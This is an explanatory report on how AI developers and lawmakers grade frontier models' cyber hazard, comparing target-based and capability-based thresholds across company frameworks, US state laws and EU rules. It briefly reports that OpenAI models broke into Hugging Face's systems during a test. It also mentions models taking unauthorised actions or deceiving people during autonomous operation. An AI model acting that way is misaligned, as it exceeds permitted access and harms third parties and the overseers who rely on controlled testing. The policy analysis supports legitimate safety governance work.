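# Grading AI Cyber Hazard by Target or by Capability

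## What a severity grade measures and what it decides

A cyber severity grade rates how dangerous an AI model's hacking ability is. Companies that build frontier models, the most advanced ones, grade them before release and sometimes during training. Safeguards depend on the grade. A company may offer a model with a low grade to anyone who signs up, but restrict one with a high grade to vetted users or not release it at all.

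There are two main ways to grade a model's cyber hazard. Target-based grading rates a model by the kinds of system it could help someone attack, such as power grids, water systems or hospitals. Capability-based grading rates it by the difficulty of the attack tasks it can perform or assist with, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended software.

Suppose that in one test a model broke into the control network of a small water plant, where the operator had never changed a factory-set password, and in another it broke a fully patched web browser, so that opening a malicious page gave away control of the user's whole computer. Someone who grades by target will rank the water plant higher because water supply is critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would endanger life or essential services. The plant's pumps and valves also depend on operational technology,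 the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. Someone who grades by capability will rank the browser higher, since trying a factory password takes almost no skill, while breaking a fully patched browser generally takes a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it) and an exploit (a working method of using a flaw to gain unauthorised access or control).

The browser finding has a real counterpart. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra had built a chain of exploits against a hardened browser, escaped the sandbox that separates web pages from the rest of the machine, and run commands on the host computer once the browser opened a single file. OpenAI cited this among its reasons for placing Astra at Critical, the top level of its scale. "Hardened" here means that a system has up-to-date patches and strong defences, but there is no settled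 standard for how strong they must be. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, reports limited consensus on what counts as best practice in security.

### From the model to the harm

Several things must happen before a model's answer can lead to an injury. An attacker, who may be anyone from an amateur to a state agency, must want to act. The model must perform a task for the attacker or help with it. The attacker must also gain access to a system, through the internet, a stolen login or a supplier. The system's defences must then fail for the attack to have an effect on the system, such as deleting files or stopping a pump. The consequence is the harm that follows, measured in deaths, injuries, money or lost services. An end-to-end attack is one that someone carries through every stage, from finding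 a way in to achieving the final effect.

Capability-based grading measures whether a model can do a task, which is near the start of this chain. Testers can give the model a copy of some software and see whether it finds the flaw, without knowing who might later use the model or against whom. The grade still depends partly on a later step, because good defences on the practice system make a task count as harder. Target-based grading starts near the end of the chain. The grader identifies systems whose failure would hurt people, then assesses whether the model could give an attacker access to them.

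Both approaches leave out links that affect the total harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, reduced the chain to four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They break the probability down further into the steps of an attack. In the simplest case, with a single average figure for each quantity, the expected harm per year is a product:

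expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

For example, if a hundred groups each make ten attempts a year, and each attempt has a 1% chance of causing $2 million of damage, the expected damage is $20 million a year. A model could double that total by raising the chance of success to 2%, by making the attack easy enough for two hundred groups to try, or by letting the same hundred groups attack victims with twice as much to lose. A test of how hard a task the model can do would detect the higher success rate. It could easily miss the other two changes, because neither requires the model to do anything that a skilled person would find difficult.

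Murray and colleagues use "uplift" for the improvement a model gives an attacker over what he could do without it. Efficacy uplift is a higher chance of success, volume uplift is a larger number of attacks, and target uplift is the ability to go after larger, more valuable or better defended victims. Target uplift matters most for comparing grades based on target with grades based on capability, because it is where greater ability gives the attacker a wider choice of victims. The team modelled nine attack scenarios using estimates from human and simulated experts. The AI systems of the time raised the expected harm in seven, and no single quantity accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. The team warns against basing decisions on the exact figures, but the pattern is still a reason to doubt that any one quantity can represent the overall risk. Murray and colleagues conclude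 that capability alone is an imperfect proxy for risk.

### Target and consequence

The phrase "an attack on a hospital" names the target, which only roughly predicts the harm. An intruder who reaches a hospital's car-park billing system has attacked critical infrastructure but may not have hurt anyone. Stopping a payroll company from paying a million people does a lot of damage, even though most governments wouldn't list the company as critical. How well the target predicts the harm depends on which machine the attacker reached, how long it stayed down and whether staff could carry on by hand.

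Much writing on the subject conflates an attack's target with its consequences. The Frontier Model Forum, for instance, describes cyber evaluations as a way to find out whether a model could help in targeting critical infrastructure or cause widespread economic damage. The first is about a target and the second about a consequence. The ordinary vocabulary of risk management may be part of the cause. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that a severity scale can measure harm directly, in fatalities or economic damage, or can substitute a potentially harmful event, such as a successful cyberattack. Both scales are legitimate, but a grader who uses the event still needs to explain how much harm usually follows from it.

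OpenAI's documents use consequences, targets and capabilities. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm by its consequences, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The passage on what could go wrong at the Critical level mentions attacks on particular targets, including military and industrial systems. OpenAI judges whether a model has reached Critical by the model's capabilities, above all against hardened systems.

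OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sets a far lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. Although the financial figure is at least a hundred times smaller, the framework's highest cyber tier describes almost word for word the same abilities as Critical. The capability threshold therefore rests on a judgement that a model with such abilities would be dangerous enough under either definition, and not on a calculation from a figure for harm.

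### Four kinds of threshold

A developer usually publishes its grades in a frontier safety framework, a policy that states its thresholds and what the developer will do when a model reaches them. A threshold is a stated level of hazard at which a developer or a law requires further tests, safeguards or a halt. When several thresholds are ranked, such as High and Critical, each step is a tier. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of threshold, and the Forum's 2026 report applies them to cyber. The table gives the trade-off the Forum sees in each kind.

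| Kind of threshold | What it sets in advance | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | The amount of computation used in training | Easiest to measure | Weak proxy: a small model may be dangerous and a large one benign |
| Capability | Abilities that would pose unacceptable risk without safeguards | Closer to the hazard than compute, easier to measure than risk | Can miss how people will use the model; tests may not measure the abilities that matter most |
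| Risk | An acceptable likelihood and size of harm | Most direct link to effects on society | Reliable estimates are hard to produce, with little past data and unfamiliar ways to fail |
| Outcome | Intolerable outcomes, with scenarios that lead to them | Ties the model to real-world harm | Complete and realistic scenarios are hard to define and test |

Compute thresholds work as a first filter. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a figure that doesn't measure hacking ability. Risk thresholds are the ideal, and other industries have partly reached it. Koessler and colleagues cite the American rule that a failure which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A cyber equivalent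 might cap the rise in the probability that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of damage. AI developers have no data comparable to aviation's decades of flights, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

Capability-based grading corresponds to capability thresholds in this scheme. As of January 2026, the Forum listed cyber thresholds for six companies and classed five as using capability thresholds and one, Meta, as using outcomes.

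Target-based grading has no row of its own. It is closest to the outcome threshold, because a successful attack on a power grid is an outcome that can be named in advance and built into a scenario. It falls short of a risk threshold because naming the grid does not establish how likely the attack is or how many people it would harm. A threshold labelled an "outcome" does not always sit near the end of the chain. Meta's three cyber outcomes are the compromise of a well-protected corporate network, the discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days, and widespread economic damage through fraud. Only the fraud outcome is a consequence. The zero-day outcome would look like a capability threshold in another company's framework, and the corporate network is a target that Meta defines by its size and the quality of its defences. What testers must observe is therefore a safer guide to a threshold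 than the category its owner has given it.

### What a grade triggers

Crossing a threshold can lead to more testing, limits on release, or limits on the developer's internal use of the model. The Frontier Model Forum, in a June 2025 report on how its members write their frameworks, described thresholds as points at which a company may pause deployment or further development until it has sufficient mitigations. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, covered twelve published policies. All twelve included deployment safeguards, nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. Those counts date from December 2025, and some of the companies have changed their policies since.

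Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release and security controls during development. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development even if the company never plans to release it, and OpenAI undertook to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. Safeguards are needed this early because someone could steal a highly capable model before its release, or the model could take unauthorised actions during a test.

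OpenAI applied these rules to its model Astra in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. The company was therefore pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, monitoring the model wherever it acted with tools, and arranging tests by government agencies and outside safety organisations. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. The company estimated that its new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

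The slowdown had causes besides the grade. In July, during a test, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI cited that incident as a reason for its wider pause in training. Smaller-scale development of Astra continued under the new controls. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

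OpenAI confirmed the Critical grade on 1 September and in the same announcement judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. These judgments are compatible because the grade describes what the model can do, while the release decision depends on the risk that remains once the safeguards are working. Adding a filter doesn't change a capability grade, so the grade cannot show how much filtering is enough. Murray and colleagues criticize capability thresholds in general on these grounds, arguing that a developer that never measures risk cannot show how much its safeguards have reduced it.

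The grade did limit access. OpenAI planned a broad release of Astra but reserved its advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers at first, with a wider programme for defenders to follow. This arrangement, called trusted access, gives vetted users abilities that the developer withholds from the general public. OpenAI restricted all use of a more specialised model. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Cyber, built to find and exploit security flaws, had gone only to a small group of vetted customers. On the same day, OpenAI opened the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, which was rated High, to every customer in its programme for authorised security work.

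## Grading by what could be attacked

To grade a model by target, a developer or lawmaker has to decide which systems to protect, how much harm an attack on them must do to count, and how closely the model must be involved in it. Each choice can change the grade even if the model stays the same. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have chosen differently on all three points.

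### Naming the targets

The simplest approach is to list sectors, such as electricity, water and health care, although governments' lists differ. A list is easy to apply, but it treats every member of a sector alike, so a water plant that serves three thousand people counts as much as one that serves three million.

The alternative is to define targets by what would happen if they failed. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a bill to regulate developers of the largest models, took this approach. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). The bill listed no sectors and defined critical infrastructure as assets, systems and networks whose loss would have a debilitating effect on physical or economic security, public health or safety in the state. A payroll company that pays millions of Californians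 might have qualified, while the small water plant with the factory-set password might not have, since its failure would be a local emergency. This kind of definition weights targets by consequence, but the grader has to estimate what a target's failure would do instead of looking the target up in a list.

California's next attempt, *California SB 53* (2025), became law in September 2025 and names no targets. Its definition of catastrophic risk refers only to numbers of people, sums of money and kinds of conduct, so an attack on a payroll company and an attack on a power grid count equally if they do the same harm. The final version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in March 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE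 Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The EU's wording lies between these. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) contains commitments that developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can sign to help them comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool. The Code's entry on cyber offence covers the risk of enabling large-scale sophisticated attacks, "including on critical systems (e.g. critical infrastructure)". Under the Code's glossary, the items after "including" are a minimum, so a signatory has to consider critical systems but can't stop there. The word "sophisticated" also brings in the difficulty of the attack, so guessing a default password would hardly qualify, even if it let the attacker disrupt a water supply.

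OpenAI reused much of this entry in its Frontier Governance Framework, keeping the phrase "including on critical systems" but leaving out the example of critical infrastructure.

### Setting the amount of harm

Most of these texts also set a minimum amount of harm. SB 1047 required mass casualties, which it did not define by number, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. SB 53 requires a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. New York's earlier version set the minimum at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amendment lowered the number of people to match California's. The difference between 50 and 100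 matters little, because no one can forecast the number of victims of a future cyberattack that closely.

Whether the grader may add attacks together matters far more. SB 1047 covered "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks", while SB 53 and the RAISE Act count harm from a single incident. Suppose criminals use a model to hold two hundred hospitals to ransom over a year, at a cost of $10 million each. The total is $2 billion, four times the SB 1047 threshold. But if each hospital is a separate incident, each loss is only 1% of SB 53's threshold. Yet the main danger OpenAI associates with its High tier is that a model could automate existing attacks and increase their volume.

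The kind of loss also matters. Both state laws count damage to tangible or intangible property. New York's excludes a fall in share value, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the same exclusion among the amendments to SB 53. It is less clear how a court would treat lost trade or cancelled surgery, which are often the largest losses when an attack stops a service without breaking anything.

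OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets by far the highest bar for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. OpenAI says it set the bar this high so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures also address smaller harms. The company tracks an ability only if the ability can be measured and could plausibly lead to severe harm. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and attackers must not have been able to cause it with the tools of about 2021.

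Developers do not share a common figure for severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) puts the large-scale economic damage that concerns them at tens of billions of dollars. It also cites the UK's National Risk Register, which defines a catastrophic event as one that kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. A blackout that destroyed $5 billion of property and killed no one would exceed the financial threshold in both California texts but not the British one, and would cause at most a fortieth of the damage that OpenAI calls severe.

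### Linking the model to the attack

Suppose criminals shut down a city's hospitals and a model played some part. The model may have explained how hospital networks are usually laid out, written step-by-step instructions for breaking into these particular hospitals, or carried out the whole attack after one command. The legal wordings differ on where to draw the line between these cases.

"Enables" is the broadest of the terms and could cover all three. An early version of SB 1047 used it with a restriction. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, a model had a "hazardous capability" if someone could use it to enable a listed harm that would be significantly more difficult to cause without it. A general explanation that anyone could find in a textbook would fail this uplift test. For attacks on critical infrastructure, the version that reached the governor required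 the model to be "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" the attack, which covers the instructions and the automated attack but probably not the general explanation.

SB 1047 also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. If a model told an intruder the water plant's factory password, which was printed in a public manual, the exclusion would probably apply. If the model logged in and stopped the pumps itself, the target, damage and skill involved would be the same, but the exclusion would be much harder to invoke because the harm would come from the model's actions.

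SB 53 is narrower still for cyberattacks. The developer's model must "materially contribute" to the harm and must carry out the cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". On a plain reading, that leaves out a hacker who directs the attack and uses the model as an assistant. Even the fully automated hospital attack might not qualify if the criminals watched its progress and could have stopped it. By contrast, expert-level assistance in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon is enough, even if a person directs everything.

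SB 1047 had a separate clause for models that act with limited human oversight, and that clause didn't specify a target. An autonomous attack on a payroll company could therefore have counted if it did $500 million of damage and would have been a sufficiently serious crime if a person had committed it. The restriction to critical infrastructure mattered mainly when a human directed the attack.

OpenAI's governance framework doesn't limit cyber offence to autonomous attacks, so it covers misuse that SB 53 appears to leave out. Its broader scope follows from the EU Code, which the framework must also satisfy. The table compares the wordings.

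| Text | Targets named | Harm required | Part the model must play |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | Critical infrastructure, defined by the effect of losing it | Mass casualties or at least $500 million | Conducts the attack or gives precise instructions |
| SB 53 | None | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property losses, in one incident | Carries out the attack without meaningful human oversight |
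| RAISE Act, as amended | None | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| EU Code | Critical systems, as a minimum | No figure in the cyber entry | Enables large-scale sophisticated attacks |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Critical systems, as one case | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | Enables large-scale sophisticated attacks |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | None in the definition of harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Has abilities that meaningfully increase the risk |

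The two bills also use these definitions differently. SB 1047 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 has no such ban, but it requires large developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The legislature defined the harm, and each developer must work out which capabilities could lead to it. An earlier version of SB 53 defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reported that amendments had merged that definition into the definition of catastrophic risk.

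### Grading attacks after they happen

Governments grade cyberattacks by their effects, though usually once an attack is under way. In 2016 the United States adopted its Cyber Incident Severity Schema, which has levels from 0 to 5. Level 5 is for an imminent threat to wide-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or American lives. Officials use the level to decide how urgently to respond and which agencies to involve.

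The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has graded cyber incidents in six categories since 2018 and applies them to every kind of victim, from government departments to individuals, according to its *Categorising UK cyber incidents*. The Jersey Evening Post's *Cyber security agencies overhaul grading system for online attacks* summarises the upper categories. A category one incident causes sustained disruption to essential services or affects national security, and leads to severe economic or social consequences or loss of life. Category two covers a serious impact on central government or a large share of the population, and category three a serious impact on a large organisation or local government. The top category combines a target with a consequence, so an intrusion into an electricity company that interrupted nothing would not meet the part of the definition that concerns essential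 services.

A purely financial scale can catch cases that a list of critical sectors would miss. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British body, grades events from one to five and considers those with a potential financial impact of £100 million or more, according to Insurance Insider's *Cyber Monitoring Centre begins categorising cyber events*. *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* (Leiserson, 2025) compares the Centre's method with the scales used for natural disasters. Its title refers to an attack in August 2025 that stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover for weeks. The attack reached category three on the Centre's scale, although most lists of critical infrastructure would not include a carmaker.

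People who grade an incident know who the victim was, can find out which systems failed, and can revise the grade as losses mount. They still have to do some forecasting, because the early hours of an attack rarely show how it will end. New Zealand's cyber agency, the NCSC, grades incidents from one to six by their potential impact.

Grading a model beforehand requires forecasting every attack someone might make with it. The European Commission lists some of what the grader would need to know: how many malicious actors there are, how able and motivated they are, how many people use the model, and how vulnerable the affected environment is. Most of this can change after the grader has finished. The same model becomes less dangerous if a hospital replaces its old computers, and more dangerous if a new criminal group begins to attack hospitals.

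The Frontier Model Forum says that, with so little past data, AI developers rely heavily on expert judgement and threat modelling, which means working out who might attack and by what steps. Analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work back to the help a model would have to give. They can also start from a model's abilities and work forward to possible misuse. The Forum recommends combining the two. Target-based grading mostly works backwards, so it will miss any disaster that nobody thought to list.

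### The case for naming targets

The main argument for target-based grading is that it reflects a widely shared judgement about which services people can least do without. Almost everyone can say whether they would rather lose a hospital's computers or an online shoe shop's, but few people have a view on how hard it should be for a model to exploit a memory error in a browser.

The consequence itself would reflect that judgement more exactly, which seems to favour SB 53's approach of counting casualties and dollars, but nobody can observe a future number of deaths. Someone assessing a model can at least establish in advance that a certain program runs in hospitals, or that a certain controller operates water pumps, so the target serves as a rough substitute for harm.

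Targets also change more slowly than techniques. SB 1047's clause on critical infrastructure doesn't mention phishing emails, stolen passwords or particular software flaws, so it would still apply if attackers replaced all three with something new. A definition based on today's hardest hacking task would need revision once that task became routine. Infrastructure does change, as when hospitals move their records to outside computing companies, but a definition based on the effect of a failure can cover those companies without an amendment.

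Non-specialists can understand and challenge a grade based on what could be attacked. A legislator or hospital manager may not be able to judge whether a model's exploit was technically impressive, but either can ask what would happen if patient records were unavailable for three days. Knowing the target also shows the developer who needs a warning. If testers found that a model could disrupt insulin pumps, the developer would know to contact the manufacturers and the hospitals that use the pumps.

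These are good reasons to state the goal of regulation in terms of targets, but weaker reasons to grade individual models that way, because a model that can attack a hospital can usually attack other targets too.

### Shared software and attacks that spread

Hospitals and shops use many of the same operating systems, email programs and remote-access tools. Suppose ten thousand organisations use one remote-access program, and three hundred of them are hospitals. A model that finds a way through the program has found a way into all ten thousand. A tester who uses this result to show that the model can attack hospitals has measured its ability to attack the program.

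Nearly every widely used program runs somewhere important, so a grader who counts every reachable target will put almost any competent hacking model in the highest tier. The grade then does little to distinguish one model from another.

The grader could try to avoid this by counting only equipment found solely in the protected sector, such as the controllers in a power station. Tests on industrial systems can measure the ability to attack such equipment, but attackers often don't need that ability. Alphr's *How GCHQ plans to protect the UK from all-out cyberwar* (2018) recounts how the WannaCry ransomware, malicious software that locks files and demands payment, infected National Health Service computers in 2017 and put parts of the service's infrastructure out of action. WannaCry spread through a flaw in Windows and needed no knowledge of medicine or medical equipment, so a grade that covered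 only specialised hospital devices would have missed it.

An attack can also spread well beyond its intended victim. In June 2017, attackers tampered with updates for M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many businesses in Ukraine used to file taxes. The updates installed NotPetya, malware that looked like ransomware but damaged computers and left no practical way to recover their files. It spread by itself between computers, using stolen passwords and the same Windows flaw as WannaCry. It reached the global networks of international companies through their offices in Ukraine. It stopped port terminals run by Maersk, the Danish shipping group, and disrupted the drug company Merck and FedEx's European delivery business. Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million, and FedEx lost about $400 million. The White House blamed the Russian military and estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

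NotPetya's first target was a Ukrainian accounting program, and few graders looking only at that target would have ranked it with a power grid. But the program gave access to thousands of companies that trusted its updates. To grade NotPetya correctly beforehand, someone would have needed to trace those connections and predict how far the malware would spread, which even its makers may not have known.

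The legal definitions also handle the case unevenly. Suppose a similar team used a frontier model today to write the malware, then chose the victim and released the attack themselves. Losses of $10 billion would far exceed SB 53's $1 billion threshold, as long as enough of them counted as property losses. But the attack would probably fall outside the law's cyber clause because humans directed it. SB 1047 would have allowed for human direction, but only if the grader could show that the damage came from attacks on critical infrastructure and that the model had conducted them or given precise instructions. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the loss would be no more than a twentieth of the financial floor for severe harm. The White House called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history, so an attack that reached OpenAI's floor would have to be much worse than any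 precedent the company could study.

Defenders of target-based grading can accept all this and still find target classes useful. Even if hospitals and shops share a flaw, an attack on a hospital may kill people, and a developer can reserve its strictest safeguards for that outcome. It might tell hospitals about the flaw first, or block a user who is plainly probing a hospital's network while allowing another to test a mock online shop set up for practice.

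European rules already distinguish incidents by target when setting reporting deadlines. Developers have two days to report that a model has led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm BCLP. The developer knows what the attack has hit by the time these deadlines apply, but before release it knows only which software the model can break, and it has to measure the model's skill to find that out.

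## Grading by how hard a task the model can perform

To grade a model by capability, a developer has to decide what makes a hacking task hard. Published thresholds usually describe this in a sentence or two that mixes several kinds of difficulty. A model can do well on one kind and badly on another, so it helps to separate them before comparing thresholds.

### Six kinds of difficulty

A task is easier if someone has already found the flaw. When a software maker releases a fix, attackers can study it to see what was wrong. A zero-day has no fix to study, so the model must find the flaw as well as exploit it. According to CNA, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The other 360 are evidence only that the model can exploit flaws that were already known.

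The target's defences also matter. A stolen password may be enough to get into a company's network, but not if logging in also requires a code from the employee's phone. An attacker can't rely on flaws that already have a fix to enter a fully patched system, so he needs a zero-day, a stolen login or a configuration mistake. But using a zero-day doesn't imply that the target had strong defences, since many undiscovered flaws are in obscure programs that have hardly any.

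Most attacks have several stages. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to write out the "kill chain", the sequence of stages an attacker must complete. To hold a hospital to ransom, an intruder might have to find a way in, gain an administrator's rights, reach the machines that hold patient records, destroy the backups and encrypt the files. A model that writes only the first exploit has completed one stage of five. Even a model that is reliable at each stage can often fail to complete a long chain. If it completes each of eight stages 90% of the time, and any failure ends the attack, it completes all eight in about 43% (0.9⁸) of its attempts. A model that notices a failure and tries another way will do much better.

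Human help can range from constant to none. One person may read every result, decide what to try next and use the model only to write commands, while another types a one-line goal and comes back the next morning. The amount of help affects the scale of attacks even when it doesn't affect their sophistication, because a person can guide only a few at once. The Forum points out that fully autonomous systems could attack many targets at the same time without a break. OpenAI also separately studies part of the ability to work without help, which it calls "long-range autonomy". This means carrying out a long series of actions without human direction, including deceiving people where the attack depends on it.

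The user's skill is different from the amount of help the user gives. An expert may type a single sentence, while a beginner may spend three weekends following the model's advice. Suppose half the exploits a model writes contain a small mistake. An experienced hacker will spot and correct the mistakes, but a beginner will get stuck on them, so the model is much less useful to the beginner.

Finally, a task can be possible but too expensive to be worth doing. If every attempt costs the same and has the same chance of success, then on average:

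cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ probability of success

A model that succeeds 2% of the time at $40 an attempt costs an average of $2,000 per success, while one that succeeds 25% of the time at $1,000 an attempt costs $4,000. The less reliable model is therefore cheaper to attack with, provided its failures don't alert the defenders. OpenAI considers cost when it decides which dangers to track. It counts a harm as new if it was not previously possible at that scale, for that kind of attacker or at that cost, so the harm from a known attack can count as new if the attack becomes cheap enough.

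These differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model can find a zero-day in a fully patched browser, but only with an expert guiding it for a week. A second model has never found a new flaw, but a beginner can point it at a company with outdated software and it will complete the whole ransomware attack for $50. The browser model ranks higher on the novelty of the flaw and the strength of the target, and the ransomware model ranks higher on the other four dimensions. In the expected-harm formula, the browser model mainly raises the chance of success against strong targets, while the ransomware model mainly increases the number of attackers and attempts. The word "capability" doesn't determine which model should get the higher grade, so the developer decides that when writing the threshold.

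### The thresholds of OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do so without a new kind of attack, by automating either end-to-end operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

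A model can also reach Critical in two ways. It can use tools, without human intervention, to find and develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems. Or it can devise and carry out new end-to-end strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI rates an ability High if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it creates a qualitatively new one. It considers new kinds of cyber operation generally the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce. The step from High to Critical is therefore mainly one from volume to novelty. Critical still ranks above High, because a model that can break many hardened systems by itself can also find and exploit useful flaws automatically.

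OpenAI has also described both levels in other words, which changes how hard they are to meet. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* described a High model as one that can develop working zero-day exploits for remote use against well-defended systems, or can meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The framework's definition of High doesn't mention zero-days, so that part of the new description is stricter, but "assist" is easier to satisfy than the framework's "automate". When OpenAI placed Astra at Critical in September 2026, it described the level as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model could meet that description with a person guiding a few of the steps, whereas the framework requires it to work "without human intervention". The newer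 description also drops the phrase "critical systems", which had added a type of target to a definition otherwise about skill.

Amazon has a single threshold, based on how much the model helps a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive hacking. The model must give that person "material uplift", beyond other publicly available research or tools, in discovering new, high-value vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation, enough that they can do both. Because uplift is measured against what is public, the grade can fall without any change in the model, for example if someone releases a free program that does the same job.

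Anthropic's wording is the broadest in the Forum's list. It covers the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples are discovering new zero-day exploit chains, developing complex malware, and running extensive, hard-to-detect intrusions. The table compares the wordings by the kinds of difficulty they mention.

| Kind of difficulty | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Amazon | Anthropic, January 2026 |
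|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the flaw | Not specified | Zero-days, or new attack strategies | New, high-value flaws | New zero-day chains, as one example |
| Target's defences | "Reasonably hardened", for end-to-end operations only | Hardened | Not specified | Not specified |
| Stages completed | All, or discovery and exploitation | Discovery and exploitation, or all | Discovery and exploitation | Varies between the examples |
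| Human help | Automated | None, or only a general goal | Exploitation automated | Any, since enhancing an attack is enough |
| User's skill | Not specified | Not specified | Moderate | Not specified |
| Cost per success | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |

The Forum finds that companies are converging on two central thresholds: enabling people with limited expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out end-to-end attacks autonomously. Amazon's wording is closer to the first and OpenAI's to the second. OpenAI does mention users in its Frontier Governance Framework, whose equivalent of High adds that the model gives substantial uplift to "small organizations". According to the Forum, frameworks generally don't discuss thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, although such attackers may be the most able to cause great harm. A state agency that already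 knows how to hack might still gain a great deal from a model that did a year's work in a week.

### Which wordings are still in force

The Forum's list gives the wordings as they stood in January 2026. OpenAI repeated its Critical definition almost word for word on 7 August, in its first announcement about Astra. Eleven days later, it said that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios reported that most of the document under revision dated from 2023. OpenAI was still using the levels on 5 November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, and it does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by the start of December.

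In an essay of 30 November, described in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI proposed another kind of capability threshold, based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It would be used alongside other evaluations. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest thing it has to a measure of a model's IQ. A perplexity threshold would detect a rise in general ability, but a developer would still need separate tests to find out whether the model could break into computer systems.

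Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, so the sentence in the Forum's list, which comes from the old version, should not be read as a current commitment. The commitment was weak even before then, because the old policy placed cyber operations among the abilities that needed further investigation and did not tie them to fixed safeguards. Amazon's sentence, too, is evidence only of the company's position in January.

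### A capability definition in law

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 put a capability-based definition into law, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and applicable in a wide range of contexts, that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One of its three examples of such tasks was enabling powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, against "a wide range of potential targets".

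The definition specified no number of deaths, dollar amount or sector. It resembled OpenAI's High level in its emphasis on automation, but it didn't require the targets to be hardened. It also covered models that could easily be modified to perform the dangerous tasks. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model, because the definition, like a company's capability grade, was based on what the model could do without them.

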